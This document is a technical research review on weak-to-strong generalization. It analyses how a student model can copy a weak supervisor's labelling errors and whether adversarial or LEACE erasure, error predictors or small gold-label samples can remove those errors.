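An adversary that sees only the student's answer cannot distinguish the truthful student from the imitator, because the chance of a supervisor error is 20% whichever answer either student gives. The choice between them then depends on the training loss, which is lower for the imitator because it fits the weak labels perfectly.

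Adding the weak label to the adversary's input makes the adversary harmful. Whenever the truthful student's answer differs from the weak label, the supervisor is wrong, so the adversary finds all 200 errors. The imitator's answer always matches the label, so comparing the two reveals no errors. The penalty therefore pushes the student to copy its supervisor. A team could easily choose this design by accident, because weak labels are already available and make an error predictor more accurate.

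If the adversary receives the true answer instead, it detects the imitator, because the imitator's answer is wrong exactly where the supervisor is wrong. The truthful student's answer gives the adversary no new information.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, made the same distinction in research on fairness. An adversary that receives only the prediction trains a classifier to make its predictions independent of a variable such as gender. If the adversary also receives the true label, the predictions only have to be independent of that variable among people with the same true label. With the true label included, their classifier on census data came within 1% of this goal for both groups and lost little accuracy. But that classifier was trained on true labels, whereas a weakly supervised student's training loss pushes it to reproduce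 the supervisor's mistakes.

An adversary with the true answer can overcome that pull, at least for ideal networks. As before, let T be the student's loss on the weak labels and A the adversary's loss, so that training minimizes T − λA:

| What the student represents | T | A | T − λA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50(1 − λ) |
| The weak label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 − 0.50λ |

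The truth has the lowest total of any representation when λ is above 1. Once the true answer is known, predicting an error is the same task as predicting the weak label. The adversary is given both the student's representation and the true answer, so A cannot exceed T, and the total is at least (1 − λ)A. Since A cannot exceed 0.50, the total cannot go below 0.50(1 − λ). This result is much better than the one for the adversary that predicts a human's answer, where the truth never had the lowest total.

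Real training may not reach this point, because the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove requires both networks to converge, which they say is hard to ensure. They also found that the task gradient could combine with the adversary's gradient into a step that helps the adversary, so they subtract the part of the task gradient that causes this. This correction would probably matter for weak supervision, because fitting the weak labels more closely makes the copied mistakes easier to detect. The adversary also needs a gold label for every question it trains on.

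The true answer is still needed even when the adversary gets the student's whole representation. Suppose the student represents both the truth and the weak label. A nonlinear adversary can find every error by comparing the two. The student can prevent this by dropping either one, and dropping the truth does not increase its loss on the weak labels. The erasure would then turn a student that represented the truth into one that only imitates the supervisor.

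### Why the direction of an error matters

LEACE has a related problem. In the two-coordinate student, *t* is the true answer and *w* the weak label, each coded as +1 or −1. The 200 errors are 100 false yeses and 100 false noes, so both coordinates average zero on the errors, as they do on the other 800 questions. Because the student already linearly guards the error variable, LEACE changes nothing, and a student that answers by reading *w* still copies all 200 mistakes.

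The remedy is to record the direction of each error. Let the signed error be +1 for a false yes, −1 for a false no and 0 when the supervisor is right. Erasing this variable directly is risky because it is correlated with the truth. A false yes can occur only when the true answer is "no", and a false no only when it is "yes", so the signed error averages +0.2 on true "no" questions and −0.2 on true "yes" questions. To remove this correlation, a team has to subtract the average for each true class from the signed error.

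| Variable erased with LEACE | Student with only *t* | Student with *t* and *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Error, without direction | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Signed error | Can only guess | Right on 800 questions, guesses on 200 |
| Signed error minus its class average | Unchanged | *t* is unchanged and *w* becomes 0.6*t* |

In the middle row, both coordinates become the average of *t* and *w*, which is zero wherever the supervisor was wrong. This helps an imitator but harms a student that had learned the truth. Erasing a detector of false yeses trained on all questions carries the same risk, because the detector can score well partly by picking out questions whose true answer is "no".

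The last row is the within-class erasure that worked well on the chest radiographs. Code the weak label as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Among questions whose true answer is "yes", an error lowers the label from 1 to 0, and among those whose true answer is "no", an error raises it from 0 to 1. After centring, both variables take the same values:

| | Signed error minus class average | Weak label minus class average |
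|---|---|---|
| True "yes", supervisor right | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| True "yes", supervisor wrong | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |
| True "no", supervisor right | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
| True "no", supervisor wrong | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

Erasing signed errors is therefore the same linear operation as erasing the weak label within each true class. To reproduce TC-LEACE exactly, a team has to use a separate variable for each class, as He and colleagues do. Each variable is zero for questions in the other class, and LEACE then removes up to two directions.

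### When the supervisor errs more on one answer

If the error rates of the two classes differ, erasing errors without their direction also removes the truth. Suppose that the supervisor is still right on 800 questions, but says "yes" too readily:

| | Weak label "yes" | Weak label "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly "yes" | 475 | 25 |
| Truly "no" | 175 | 325 |

The error rate is now 5% on true "yes" questions and 35% on true "no" questions, so the true answer helps to predict errors. A student that represents only *t* loses it to LEACE and can only guess. For a student that represents both *t* and *w*, erasure replaces *t* with a mixture of the two:

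- 0.78 on the 475 questions where the supervisor rightly said "yes";
- −0.42 on the 25 where it wrongly said "no";
- 0.06 on the 175 where it wrongly said "yes";
- −1.15 on the 325 where it rightly said "no".

The sign of this coordinate now matches the weak label on every question. A student that answered all 1,000 questions correctly by reading *t* would copy all 200 of the supervisor's mistakes after the erasure. Refitting the answer layer on gold labels would correct most of these mistakes, since answering "yes" only when the coordinate is above 0.4 gets 975 questions right.

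Complete erasure has a similar effect. A student whose answers are independent of supervisor error can be right on at most 90.6% of questions, and it reaches that limit by copying about 94 of the supervisor's false yeses. The loss of the adversary that receives only the student's answer also starts to favor the imitator, at 0.47 compared with 0.42 for the truthful student. Erasing signed errors within each class avoids these problems, because *t* does not vary within a class.

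A model supervisor's error rate can differ greatly between correct and incorrect answers. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open language models write programs and then judge whether each program was correct, using software tests for the gold labels. On one benchmark, Qwen3-Coder accepted 72% of its programs, although only 40% passed the tests. Together with the reported accuracy, these rates imply that it misjudged about 18% of the correct programs and 65% of the incorrect ones. On another benchmark, gpt-oss accepted 45% of its programs, although 80% passed, which implies that it misjudged about 50% of the correct programs and 24% of the incorrect ones. A team therefore cannot assume that a supervisor's errors are unrelated to the true answer, or even guess whether it will err more often on correct or incorrect answers.

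### Errors and difficulty

Supervisors make more mistakes on hard questions, so a predictor of error may mostly detect difficulty. Suppose the supervisor in the original example makes 150 of its 200 mistakes on 300 hard questions, equally often in both directions, and the student has a third coordinate marking those questions. Erasing the error variable deletes this coordinate and leaves *t* and *w* unchanged. The student still represents every mistake but no longer represents which questions are hard, which it might need for calibrating its confidence.

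Recording the direction of errors does not necessarily prevent the erasure from removing difficulty too. On hard questions, the weak label is "yes" less often when the true answer is yes and more often when it is no, so TC-LEACE's two directions include difficulty. A team could instead combine the two class variables into a single centred signed error. If hard questions cause about as many false yeses as false noes, the two effects cancel, and LEACE removes the supervisor's mistakes from *w* without affecting the difficulty coordinate. However, the single variable guards the weak label only on average across the two classes, so some trace of the label may remain within each class.

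There is good evidence that error predictors rely on difficulty. When Campos and colleagues trained predictors on Qwen3-Coder's judgments in one programming language and tested them on another, the best had an AUROC of 0.73. When they compared only programs written for the same problem, the AUROC fell to about 0.62. The predictors were mainly identifying problems on which the judge was unreliable. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, across questions, adding hidden states from early in a model's reasoning to question difficulty did little to improve predictions of correctness, though the hidden states could separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

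The chess results agree, but they also show that difficulty is only part of the explanation. The filter built by Uzunoğlu and colleagues favored easier puzzles. To test whether this explained its success, they gave students randomly chosen puzzles with the same mix of difficulty. This helped the two smaller students, but the two larger ones did slightly worse than with an ordinary random sample, so the filter's benefit for them must have come from something else.

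The filter's predictor also depended heavily on the weak model's answer. Its AUROC was 0.96 on activations from the end of the answer, but 0.74 on activations from the end of the question. A student is given only the question, so its own representation of supervisor error may be closer to the weaker signal, unless it can predict the supervisor's answer.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues compressed the weak model's activations to the 16 directions with the most variance, and a nonlinear predictor of the model's errors still reached an AUROC of 0.87. Those directions contain 65% of the total variance, so the information that predicts errors overlaps with much of what the model represents. Deleting all 16 would be very destructive. For a single error score, LEACE would delete only one direction and leave the nonlinear information in place.

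Error predictors can also fail on new data. Campos and colleagues trained several predictors on Qwen3-Coder's activations for one coding benchmark. On a second benchmark, the predictors' AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.49, no better than chance. An eraser based on such a predictor might remove something unrelated to the supervisor's errors on the new questions.

Campos and colleagues also looked for a small part of the representation that controls the judge's verdict. They learned six directions such that swapping their values between two programs also swapped the verdicts. For Qwen3-Coder, these directions predicted errors in a new programming language better than random directions did. For gpt-oss, at the layers where the swaps almost always worked, they predicted errors no better than random directions. So the part of a model that determines its answer may not predict whether that answer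 is wrong, and erasing that part would be closer to erasing the weak label.

### EleutherAI's attempt to do without gold labels

An approach that needs fewer resources is to treat disagreement as a sign of error. If the student's knowledge suggests "no" and the weak label is "yes", the label may be wrong. EleutherAI tested this in the replication described earlier, where Qwen1.5 0.5B supervises Llama 3 8B on 21 datasets.

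Before any weak-to-strong training, the team trained simple models, called probes, to predict the weak labels from the student's activations. One was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The other, a nearest-neighbour probe, gave each question the typical label of the 50 questions with the most similar activations. The team reasoned that the truth may be more prominent in the pretrained student's activations than the weak model's idiosyncrasies. A probe too simple to fit every weak label might then predict the correct answer even where the supervisor's label is wrong.

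The team used the probes in three ways:

- they used the probe's predictions directly, in place of a fine-tuned student;
- they dropped the 10% of training examples on which the probe disagreed most with the weak label, then trained the student on the rest;
- they replaced all the weak labels with the probe's predictions and trained the student on those.

They also tried TopoFilter, a published method for removing suspicious labels, which dropped more than 10% of the data on seven datasets.

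All of these did poorly compared with plain training on the weak labels, beating it occasionally but doing badly on many datasets. Changing the layer, the number of neighbours or the penalty did not produce a clearly better version. Two rounds of relabelling the data with the trained student and then training a fresh copy did not consistently help either. The confidence loss from the 2023 experiments beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

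These experiments filtered and relabelled data rather than erasing anything from the student's representation, so they are only indirect evidence about erasure. But they cast doubt on whether disagreement can supply the error labels that erasure would need.

EleutherAI's explanation is that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, which would leave erasure little to improve. A copy trained on gold labels can still score higher, because those labels may teach the task in addition to eliciting what the student already knows. But plain training probably leaves some room for improvement, since students in the study of similarity between models copied avoidable mistakes. EleutherAI also warns that its negative results may not apply to larger models.

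Another possible explanation is that the probes learn the supervisor's mistakes too. They are trained on the weak labels, so they can reproduce any error that follows a pattern in the student's activations. Suppose 150 of the supervisor's 200 errors follow such a pattern and 50 are random. A probe that fits the pattern disagrees with the weak labels only on the 50 random errors. Dropping 100 examples would then remove those 50 errors along with 50 correct labels, leaving 150 errors among 900 labels, or 16.7%.

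The errors that remain are also the ones students are most likely to copy, since random errors have no pattern to learn. Burns and colleagues found that students started copying errors much sooner when the errors followed a very simple rule, such as favoring the longest prompt. Looking for disagreement with a probe would therefore mainly find the errors that do the least harm.

### Newer evidence on disagreement

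Later results are more encouraging. The agent-made methods that Wen and colleagues describe include three that estimate which weak labels are wrong, for a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student on chat preferences:

| Method | PGR |
|---|---|
| Keep the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's activations | 0.75 |
| Estimate the supervisor's error rates and correct the labels accordingly | 0.78 |
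| Find a likely truth direction without labels and give little weight to examples where it disagrees with the weak label | 0.93 |

All three far outscored the researchers' hand-tuned methods. Like EleutherAI's filter, the first method in the table uses both a logistic probe and nearest neighbours, but it discards half of the data instead of a tenth. The second is close to a predictor of signed errors. It estimates separately how often the supervisor labels a question "yes" when the true answer is "yes" and when it is "no", and lets both rates vary from question to question.

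None of the three methods trains on gold labels, but gold labels helped to select them. The agents could submit predictions for scoring on the test set without limit, so the test set worked as a validation set. A student's disagreement with the labels is useful only if its own predictions are already reasonably good. The second method was the one that gave no clear gain at production scale, where the larger model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels.

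A second model can help detect wrong answers without any training on the weak labels. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how improbable one language model's answer is under another model. On a broad multiple-choice test, this detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. It reached 0.84 when a 7-billion-parameter model scored the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. This method avoids fitting a probe to the supervisor's mistakes, but it misses mistakes that both models share. For one pair of models with similar accuracy on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance.

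A team with several supervisors can also look for disagreement among them. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, did this for individual steps of reasoning about biology, where expert labels are very expensive. They sorted steps by whether the supervisors agreed on the step itself and on similar steps, then used these categories to choose training data. A model trained this way performed competitively with fewer weak labels. However, the supervisors had access to each question's true final answer, so the method reduced the need for gold labels only for the intermediate steps.

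Another option is to use gold labels from other tasks. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a classifier to predict whether the student could answer a question correctly. Where the classifier's score was high, they replaced the weak label with the student's own answer, and elsewhere they adjusted the weak label towards the labels of similar questions. With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, PGR rose from 0.45 to 0.71 on science questions, from 0.18 to 0.41 on yes/no reading questions and from 0.21 to 0.45 on commonsense reading questions. The classifier gave harder questions lower scores, so this method too relies most on the weak supervisor where the supervisor is likely to be wrong.

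A team could also use such a substitute for erasure itself, by treating a probe's answers as the truth and erasing the weak label within each class of answer. If the probe is right, this gives the same result as erasing signed errors with gold labels. But the eraser preserves whatever the probe answers, including any of the supervisor's mistakes it has learned. Neither disagreement alone nor any amount of unlabelled data can show whether the probe is right or has learned those mistakes.

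## How many gold labels the choice requires: supervisors that look alike

Weak labels alone are compatible with almost any set of mistakes. In the running example, a team has 1,000 weak labels. Even if the team knows that 200 of them are wrong, those could be any 200. Each possibility implies different true answers but the same weak labels.

Romano Li and Xunfan Cai make this point more generally in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a theoretical paper on choosing among several weak supervisors. They study tasks whose answers are numbers, so a weak label is the truth plus the supervisor's error. If we add any function *h* of the question to the truth and subtract it from every supervisor's error, no weak label changes:

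truth + error = (truth + *h*) + (error − *h*)

More unlabelled questions don't help, and neither do more supervisors, because the same *h* cancels for all of them. Comparing supervisors shows how their errors differ but not what the errors have in common. Looking for supervisor errors without gold labels therefore requires an assumption about the truth. For example, the agent-made methods for chat preferences assumed that the student's own preferences were roughly right, which can be a good assumption but can only be confirmed with gold labels.

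### Two worlds with the same data

Li and Cai give an example in which this ignorance changes what a team should do. Each question has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The student is a linear model that can use only *u* and *z*. There are two supervisors:

- supervisor 1 answers 2*u* + *z* + *v*;
- supervisor 2 answers −2*u* + *z* − *v*.

In world A the true answer is *u*/2 + *v*, and in world B it is the exact opposite, −*u*/2 − *v*. The questions, the weak labels and the trained students are the same in both worlds. The average squared errors are not:

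| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Training a student on supervisor 1's labels reduces the error by 3 in world B and increases it by 1 in world A. Without gold labels, any rule for deciding whether this training helps is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

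The best mixture of the two supervisors also changes, with supervisor 1 getting 5/8 of the weight in world A and 3/8 in world B. Weighting them equally is the safest choice and gives an error of 2.25 in both worlds, compared with 2 for the best mixture.

Knowing that the student can represent the truth would help only partly. If the true answer were *u*/2 in one world and −*u*/2 in the other, training on either supervisor would reduce the error by 1 in both worlds, so the team would know that training helps. But the best weights would still differ, at 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other.

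These results concern the choice among supervisors for a linear student, so applying them to erasure is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one here. Supervisor 1's error is 1.5*u* + *z* in world A and 2.5*u* + *z* + 2*v* in world B. An eraser aimed at that error should remove a different direction in each world, and the unlabelled data can't be used to tell which world is the true one.

### Errors the student would have filtered out

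The example also shows that a supervisor's error does not reach the student whole. A linear student learns the function closest to the weak labels among those it can represent. It inherits the part of the error that depends on *u* and *z* in full, and it filters out the part that depends on *v*. For students of this kind, Li and Cai show that

student's error = gold-trained student's error + inherited part

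gain over the supervisor = filtered part − gold-trained student's error

In world B, supervisor 1 has an error of 11.25, of which the student inherits 7.25 and filters out 4. A student trained on gold labels has an error of 1 because it cannot use *v*. The student trained on supervisor 1's labels therefore has an error of 1 + 7.25 = 8.25, and its gain is 4 − 1 = 3.

A supervisor's accuracy can thus be a poor guide to its value to the student. In another example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error. In a simulation with many supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did.

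A predictor of all supervisor errors may therefore detect mainly errors that the student does not inherit. Suppose a predictor takes supervisor 1's activations in world B as input and detects only the part of the error that depends on *v*. It explains 36% of the supervisor's squared error but none of the error that the student inherits. The predictor would look useful when tested against gold labels, but its output would be uncorrelated with the student's representation, so LEACE would remove nothing.

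A better target would be the questions that both the supervisor and the trained student get wrong. In the running example, the ordinary student copies 120 of the supervisor's 200 mistakes. But a student whose layers keep learning may become able to represent errors it couldn't at first, so the team would have to repeat the check during training.

### Misfit is not always improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved an earlier result for a single supervisor. They call the student's squared error on the weak labels its misfit, and they showed that

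student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with the supervisor's labels. The proof is geometric. Training picks the function closest to the weak labels from the set available to the student. If that set is convex and includes the truth, then the weak labels, the student and the truth form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows as in Pythagoras' theorem. The set is convex when, for example, training changes only the last linear layer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy loss.

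Measuring misfit takes no gold labels, but the guarantee linking it to the gain holds only if the student can represent the truth, at least approximately. In the two worlds above, the student can't, and supervisor 1's student has a misfit of 1 in both but a gain of −1 in one and 3 in the other. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the weak model with the smallest difference between its error and the misfit, but measuring that error takes gold labels.

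Erasure can break the same condition. Suppose a team fits a linear answer layer on the weak labels after erasing a concept from the two-coordinate student. With answers coded as +1 or −1, a supervisor that is wrong on 20% of questions has a mean squared error of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

| What the team erases | Misfit | Supervisor's error − misfit | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
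| The weak label within each true class | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| The weak label across all questions | 1 | −0.2 | 1 |

Both erasures make the student fit the weak labels worse. In the second row, this is pure improvement, and the student's answer has the right sign on every question. In the third row, the truth is no longer a linear function of what remains, so the inequality doesn't hold, and using it anyway would give a negative error, which is impossible. A team therefore can't conclude from a rise in misfit that an erasure has removed mistakes.

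### What different decisions cost

Li and Cai work out how many gold labels a team needs for various decisions when it draws the questions at random. The number needed to decide whether training on a supervisor helps depends mainly on the size of the gain. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many gold labels.

The same rule applies to testing an erasure. Suppose two versions of a student are compared, and on 10% of questions one is right and the other wrong. The team needs roughly 1,000 gold labels for a 2-point difference in accuracy to reach ordinary statistical significance, and about 4,000 for a 1-point difference.

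Judging many supervisors at once can require few extra gold labels. In one set of simulations, the part of the weak labels that the student could not absorb was the same for every supervisor, and about 100 to 110 gold labels were enough to judge all of them correctly 90% of the time, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When that part was independent across supervisors, the number of gold labels needed rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

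Deciding how much weight to give each supervisor is harder. The expected loss from imperfect weights is roughly proportional to the number of independent differences between the candidate students, divided by the number of gold labels. Five supervisors produce at most four such differences, whether the student's representation has 768 dimensions or 4,096, but finding a direction to erase requires estimating one number per dimension.

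This suggests that a team with few gold labels could fit several erasers without them, for instance by removing shared canonical components at different thresholds, and use the gold labels only to choose between the resulting students. The weakness is that all of these students might be bad.

With three or more supervisors, the choice requires even fewer gold labels if each supervisor's answers are a multiple of the truth plus an error unrelated to the students trained on the other supervisors. Unlabelled data then determine everything needed for the weights except one number, which we can estimate from a modest gold sample. But we can't confirm this assumption from unlabelled data, and it probably fails for language models that share many of their mistakes.

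Gold labels on a random sample can also miss the questions that matter most. If one kind of question makes up 0.1% of the data, a random sample of 1,000 questions contains none of them 37% of the time. Li and Cai construct datasets in which the supervisors and students have identical average statistics, but one dataset needs far more gold labels because its important questions are rarer. An error predictor trained on a random sample has the same problem if the supervisor's worst mistakes are on rare questions.

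### When weak supervisors are worth using

A team could also ignore the weak supervisors and train only on gold labels. Li and Cai compare this with using the same gold labels to weight the supervisors. There are few weights, so a small sample is enough to estimate them well. But even the best mixture of supervisors leaves some error, *R*, that more gold labels cannot reduce. Training on gold labels alone has no such limit if the student can represent the truth, but the student has to learn many more numbers. Their count, *d*, is the effective number of dimensions that the truth occupies in the student's representation.

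Weak supervisors therefore win when gold labels are few compared with *d* and the best mixture already captures most of the truth. If the candidate students differ in *k* independent ways and the noise in a gold label has variance σ², the advantage ends at roughly

number of gold labels = σ²(*d* − *k*) / *R*

For example, with five supervisors, *k* is 4. If *d* is 200 and *R* is a tenth of the noise variance, weighting the supervisors works better with up to about 1,960 gold labels.

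A team can't use this as a rule in advance, because *R* depends on the unknown truth. The calculation also assumes normally distributed features and equal noise on every question, and all the paper's experiments use synthetic data. The calculation leaves out a natural combination of the two methods, weighting the supervisors first and then reusing the gold labels to correct the student's remaining errors. This might stay ahead for longer.

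### Counting errors in 1,000 gold labels

To erase signed errors, a team needs examples of both false yeses and false noes. Suppose the classes are balanced and the supervisor is equally accurate on both. If the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, checking it against 1,000 random gold labels will turn up about 100 mistakes in each direction. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the same check will turn up about 10 in each direction, and chance could easily make that 5 or 15. If the 2% supervisor instead makes nine false yeses for every false no, the team will find only about two false noes.

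For each true class, the eraser has to estimate one direction. The table applies the approximation from the radiograph experiment to 500 gold labels for each true class, and gives the length of the noise in that estimate in standard deviations:

| Supervisor's error rate | Mistakes in each direction | 16 dimensions | 768 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 7.2 |
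| 5% | 25 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 13 |
| 2% | 10 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 20 |

If a linear classifier separates two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, their averages are about 1.3 standard deviations apart. Even with 100 mistakes in each direction, the noise in 768 dimensions is more than twice that distance. This agrees with the radiograph experiment, where about 100 images of the rarest kind were too few to remove the tube reliably.

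Compressing the representation first should help if the compression keeps the information about errors. With 16 dimensions and a 20% error rate, the noise is about a third of the separation in this comparison. With a 2% error rate, the noise and the separation are about equal.

A team would need about 5,000 gold labels to reach the radiograph team's minimum of 50 examples per combination if its supervisor had a 2% error rate, ten times as many as at 20%. A student that avoided all of the more accurate supervisor's mistakes could also beat it by only 2 points, compared with 20 for the other supervisor. The more accurate supervisor therefore requires 100 times as many gold labels per point of possible improvement.

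A predictor that only ranks weak labels by how likely they are to be wrong needs fewer gold labels. In the chess experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues' predictor had an AUROC of 0.76 when trained on 100 gold labels, 0.84 on 1,000, 0.89 on 10,000 and 0.96 on 50,000. If the predictor's scores also included the direction of each error, fitting the eraser to them on all the unlabelled questions would reduce the eraser's sampling noise, but it would not correct mistakes in the scores.

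A predictor trained on many gold labels from another dataset can outperform one trained on fewer labels from the target dataset. The multiple-choice predictor with an AUROC of 0.92 was trained on about 100,000 gold labels from a different benchmark. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained predictors on each benchmark's own gold labels, typically 1,000 to 10,000, the average AUROC was 0.82. But a predictor trained on chess scored only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions.

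A team that borrows a predictor still needs to check it on the new task. Suppose a filter keeps the labels with the best scores, and the team checks a sample of them and finds that 5% are wrong. By the formula that Uzunoğlu and colleagues use, the sample has to include about 600 labels for the team to be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of all the kept labels are wrong.

### Training the student on the gold labels instead

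The obvious objection is that a team with 1,000 gold labels could simply train the student on them. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested how best to divide a labelling budget between gold and weak labels. They assumed that a weak label costs a tenth as much as a gold one. A model with 0.5 billion parameters supplied the weak labels, and the student was Llama 3 8B, which they trained first on the weak labels and then on the gold ones. These were the best results on three language tasks:

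| Budget, in units of one gold label | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At a budget of 257, the best plan spent about half on weak labels. At about 1,000, weak labels contributed little, and on a slightly different set of five tasks the best plan bought none. Removing the supervisor's mistakes from the student could hardly help much at that larger budget. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to weak labels, because a team that already has them doesn't need to pay for them.

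The objection gets stronger as students improve. On a broad test of knowledge, 256 or 1,024 gold labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama 3 8B, but they brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten gold labels. Much stronger students are available now, so a few gold labels may well be enough on familiar tasks. Mallen and Belrose caution that pretraining data contains a lot of text resembling these tasks, which makes the knowledge easier to bring out.

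Results can be very different on less familiar tasks such as chess, where a 1.7-billion-parameter student solved only 0.2% of puzzles after training on 1,000 gold labels, compared with 23% after training on 50,000. Yet 1,000 gold labels were enough for an error predictor with an AUROC of 0.84. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared equal numbers of filtered weak labels and gold labels, the filtered labels produced the better student in 8 of 12 cases. They did not report results for students trained with the help of the 1,000-label predictor, so it is unclear how much of this benefit a small gold sample could provide.

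Better evidence for small samples comes from chat preferences. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), researchers trained a probe on 500 gold labels and used its predictions as labels for training a language model on preferences. Across several model sizes, models trained directly on gold labels overtook this method only when they had somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 of them. In that experiment, using 500 gold labels to label other data worked better than training directly on 1,000. But the probe predicted the right answer, not a supervisor's mistakes, and the experiment had no weak supervisor whose labels it could correct.

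An eraser for signed errors would have to beat both of these uses of the same gold labels. This seems possible when the supervisor is wrong on 20% of questions and the student can't learn the task from 1,000 examples. When the supervisor is wrong on 2%, the eraser has only about 20 mistakes to learn from, while direct training can use all 1,000 answers, so a team should probably train on the gold labels.
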